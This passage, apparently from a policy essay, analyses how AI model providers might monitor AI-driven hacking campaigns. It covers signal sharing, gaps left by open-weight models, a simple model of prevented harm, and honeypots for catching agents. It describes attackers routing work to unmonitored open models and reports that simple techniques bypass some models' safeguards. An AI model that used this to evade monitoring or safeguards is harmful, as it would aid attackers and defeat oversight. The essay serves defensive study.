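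Card networks can overcome some of this reluctance because their rules determine who bears a loss. Since October 2015, if a thief uses a counterfeit copy of an American chip card at a shop that can't read chips, the shop's bank has generally borne the loss, which it can pass on to the shop. After a breach, the networks can also make the breached shop's bank compensate card issuers, so issuers that trace stolen cards to a common shop may get some money back. Target, for example, agreed in 2015 to pay Visa's issuers up to $67 million after a breach.

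No organisation can assign the losses from a hacking campaign to model providers in this way. Suppose six providers could prevent $3 million of harm a year by each spending $200,000 on sharing, but each would save only $100,000 itself. The scheme would prevent far more harm than its total cost of $1.2 million, but each provider would lose $100,000 by joining. A provider may even benefit from not sharing if an attacker it has banned moves to a rival.

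Governments could make providers liable for ignoring credible warnings, but providers might then prefer not to receive them. Large customers could instead require their AI suppliers to take part in signal sharing. This would give providers a commercial reason to join without making each warning a legal risk.

Intermediaries could already do part of a card network's job. OpenRouter and the large cloud platforms sell models from several companies, so they can see when one customer switches between those models. They could score the customer's combined activity for signs of hacking and warn every provider involved. They would not see the activity of an operator who bought access from each provider directly.

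## What open-weight models leave uncovered

Sharing signals doesn't help providers detect an agent if none of them receives its requests. Coverage is the fraction of offensive agent work that passes through a provider able and willing to monitor it. Coverage is incomplete when a provider chooses not to monitor, and when attackers download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

The coverage figure depends heavily on what one counts. An operator might use a downloaded model for 90% of a campaign's tokens, mostly to sort through stolen files, and a commercial model for the 10% that involves breaking in. Coverage would be only 10% by tokens, but the commercial provider could still block the break-in, which the rest of the campaign depends on. A provider that wants to know how much harm it can prevent should therefore give more weight to the steps an attacker can't do without.

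### Where the model runs

Whether anyone can monitor an open-weight model depends on whose computers it runs on.

| Where it runs | Who can read the requests | What else could expose the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own hardware | Only the attacker | Activity on the target's network |
| Rented hardware | Normally only the attacker | The same, plus payment details and the rented machine's connections |
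| A hosting company's API | The host | The same, plus everything else an API provider sees |

A lone hacktivist would probably have to rent hardware or pay a host to run the largest open-weight models, though a state agency could buy enough hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 44 times as much as a top graphics card for a home computer holds. Smaller models need much less. For example, gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight coordinator in Brown and colleagues' experiment, fits on a single data-centre processor.

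The host may be the model's own developer. Z.ai says it screens risky requests to its GLM-5.3 model and monitors the model's work, but Baptista and Chen report that critics say such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download the model. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies if it later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

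### How far open models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the cyber skills of open-weight models with those of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tests of particular skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

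*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to October 16, 2026. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap widened after July. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged in general ability by an average of only four months since January.

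A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability if the best models are improving fast. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, includes these results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
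| Complete attacks on that company | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Known browser flaws turned into the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The simulated company, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The best closed models can therefore break into targets that one of the strongest models of a few months ago could not.

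Open models are improving quickly too. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the firm's test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done the same. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

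For some attacks, an open-weight model is already good enough. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its public code but not yet in users' browsers. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and produced attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. If a target takes weeks to install a fix, an attacker loses little by using a model that is six months behind the best ones.

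The gap is also smaller for attackers than these tests suggest, because the testers turned off the closed models' safeguards. A criminal using a public version would have to get past its classifiers and refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found much the same with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times. On a monitored service, each attempt would leave a record.

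Price is another reason to use open models. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. The difference may not matter to attackers with stolen API keys, because they don't pay for their usage.

### What attackers are known to use

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands to run on victims' computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so a company other than the attacker handled the requests. LAMEHUG was much simpler than an agent campaign, but it shows that even state hackers don't always run open models privately.

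Some operators, including GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, combine several models. GTG-50020 ran a public attack framework behind a local model gateway, a program that forwards the framework's requests to a model. Anthropic does not identify the models behind this gateway. Such a program would let an operator send difficult steps to a commercial model through a stolen key and everything else to a downloaded model.

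A model's name can also wrongly suggest that another company's monitoring doesn't cover its users. When Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude, Anthropic's monitoring covered those users even though they had chosen a different company's model.

No one knows how much hacking is done with open-weight models. Anthropic's cases include only attackers who used Claude. A campaign run entirely on the attacker's hardware leaves no record with any provider. The victim's logs may show that an agent was at work but not which model it used, as happened at Hugging Face.

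One could instead look for a rise in attacks after a strong open model comes out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed, along with more reports of hacks. Lambert still largely stands by his earlier view but is now nervous about it. Neither period provides strong evidence about open models, because attacks can take months to come to light and defenders also use AI to find flaws.

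### How much harm monitoring could prevent

Suppose providers cover 70% of offensive agent activity and detect half of that in time to stop it. Of the operators they detect, 40% do not carry on equally well elsewhere. If harm is proportional to activity, monitoring prevents

*0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14*

or 14% of the harm. Of every 100 equally harmful campaigns, providers cover 70 and detect 35 in time, but 21 of those continue with another model or account. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

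Raising coverage to 0.8 would prevent 16% of the harm. Raising detection to 0.6 would prevent 16.8%, and raising the share who don't carry on to 0.5 would prevent 17.5%. The same increase prevents the most harm when applied to the smallest factor. Even perfect detection would prevent only 28% if the other two factors stayed the same.

As open models catch up, the third factor should fall, because more blocked operators will have a good replacement. Coverage should fall too, because more attackers will start with an open model. The next table shows the effect with detection held at 0.5.

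| Capability gap | Covered | Don't carry on equally well | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.8 | 0.6 | 24% |
| As in the first example | 0.7 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Narrow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Almost none | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75% |

Between the second and third rows, the fall in coverage alone would reduce the harm prevented from 14% to 10%, and the fall in the last factor alone would reduce it to 7%, so the ease of replacing a model matters more here. In the last row, perfect detection would prevent only 1.5% of the harm. If providers also covered every campaign, they would prevent 5%.

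A provider can improve its detector but has little control over how good its competitors' open models are. It can partly control the last factor by making its safeguards stricter for abilities that open models lack and looser for those they already have.

### Does this make monitoring pointless?

Some critics argue that attackers can download a model that is good enough for their work and use it where nobody can watch them. They conclude that anyone likely to be caught on a commercial service will switch, so monitoring stops only careless attackers, while every honest customer loses privacy and risks being wrongly refused.

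In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe supports the first step. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so private agents that are fairly good at many tasks could transform it. This is plausible for weakly defended targets. If Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of completing an attack like The Last Ones, and each attempt is independent, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

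Someone attacking a hard target, such as Zero Energy's network, would gain a lot from the newest closed models, so a provider that blocks the attacker may stop the attack altogether. Monitoring therefore helps organisations with good security most and a small clinic with old software least. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues open models help defenders too, because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

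Even for hard targets, the advantage is temporary. If the lag stays at six or seven months, open models will match today's best closed ones around the middle of 2027. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Z.ai gave them a little more time by delaying the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders can fix some flaws in two weeks, but replacing a hospital's old computers takes longer.

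Nobody else can read the requests sent to an open-weight model when the attacker controls the hardware it runs on. If a hosting company runs the model, that company can read them. In either case, the target can still notice the intruder.

Attackers also haven't all switched to open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, but Anthropic was still disrupting operations that used Claude in August. GTG-50020 tried to get an unreleased Claude model. Some attackers clearly still want the best closed models, but these cases don't show what most attackers prefer, because Anthropic would not have seen those who had already left.

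Switching also takes time. An operator has to get the hardware or find a host, adapt the scaffold's instructions to the new model, and check that long runs still work. A gateway can reduce much of this work to changing a setting. The delay is most useful if the victim learns of the attack in the meantime.

The 14% estimate leaves out such warnings. Anthropic contacted victims and authorities about the GTG-50014 attacks, which gave the victims a chance to replace stolen passwords even if the attackers found another model. If warnings and delays prevented a quarter of the harm from detected operators who carry on, the total harm prevented would rise from 14% to about 19%. With almost no capability gap, it would rise from 0.75% to 4.3%, and warnings and delays would account for more than four-fifths of that 4.3%.

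Monitoring still has some value, but as the gap between open-weight models and providers' own models narrows, a provider should put more effort into identifying and warning victims. Reading a lot of private material also becomes harder to justify if the attackers who matter most are using other models.

### Hosts and computing suppliers

A company that hosts an open-weight model can use almost all the same signals as the model's developer, including activation probes, because it has the weights. A small host may not have the staff to build detectors for each new model, but the developer could publish a trained probe with the weights. Attackers could then practise against the probe in private, so the host should combine it with account details and records of past activity.

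The larger problem is that attackers can choose their host. If 18 of 20 hosts monitor their traffic, a careful attacker can use one of the other two. Large customers and payment companies could press hosts to monitor, and model licences might help. Kimi K3's licence already requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement could require monitoring. But these licence conditions don't apply to internal use, and a criminal is unlikely to follow them anyway.

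Companies that rent out computers see less than API providers do. They know who is paying, how many processors the customer uses, and which network addresses the machines contact. They normally don't see the prompts, so a rented machine running Kimi K3 for an intruder may look the same as one running it for a homework app.

Companies that rent out servers can notice attacks launched from them. One GTG-50014 attacker used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Amazon could notice that much downloading, but a security researcher might do the same. An attacker can also rent processors to run the model from one company and launch the attacks from another, so neither company sees both the model's activity and the attacks.

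Identity checks on customers who rent processors may be more useful here than traffic monitoring. Far fewer customers rent enough processors to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model than open an API account, so the checks would inconvenience fewer honest people. They would do little to stop attackers who use smaller models, stolen cloud accounts or their own hardware.

### Catching agents at the target

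The target's network is the only place where an intrusion has to appear, whichever model the attacker uses. The target can look for the usual signs of an intrusion, such as a password used from an unfamiliar machine, but may have only hours to respond.

The tests of AI hacking provide little evidence of how often such defences would work. UK AISI and CAISI warn that The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. An attacker who needs seven attempts to break into a real company gives its staff a chance to notice each one, so an open model's lower reliability is more of a handicap in practice than in a laboratory.

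Decoys can further improve the odds of detection. A honeypot is a fake system that no employee has a reason to use, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because there is little legitimate activity to flag by mistake. Companies can also plant fake passwords among real files. An agent that tries every password it finds is especially likely to set off this trap.

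Some decoys are designed to identify AI agents in particular. *LLM Agent Honeypot*, published in October 2024 by Reworr and Volkov of the non-profit Palisade Research, describes a fake server containing text that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The system also measured how quickly each visitor replied, because a person would usually take longer than a model. In about three months, it recorded more than eight million attack attempts but only eight possible AI agents.

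Those results predate the campaigns of 2026, so agents are probably a much larger share of attackers now. The method also misses agents that ignore instructions they find in a target's files, and newer models are generally better at ignoring them. A company defending itself doesn't need to know whether an intruder is a human or an agent, since it should remove either from its network.

However, recognising agents could help measure coverage. Security researchers could put a different random password in each of 1,000 decoys and ask providers to search their traffic for the passwords. If agents broke into 200 decoys and providers found 120 of the stolen passwords in tool results, at least 60% of those intrusions would have passed through a participating provider. (These numbers are also invented.) The search would reveal almost nothing about honest customers, because they would have no reason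 to have the passwords. It would still miss careful attackers who recognise decoys, so coverage of dangerous campaigns might be lower.
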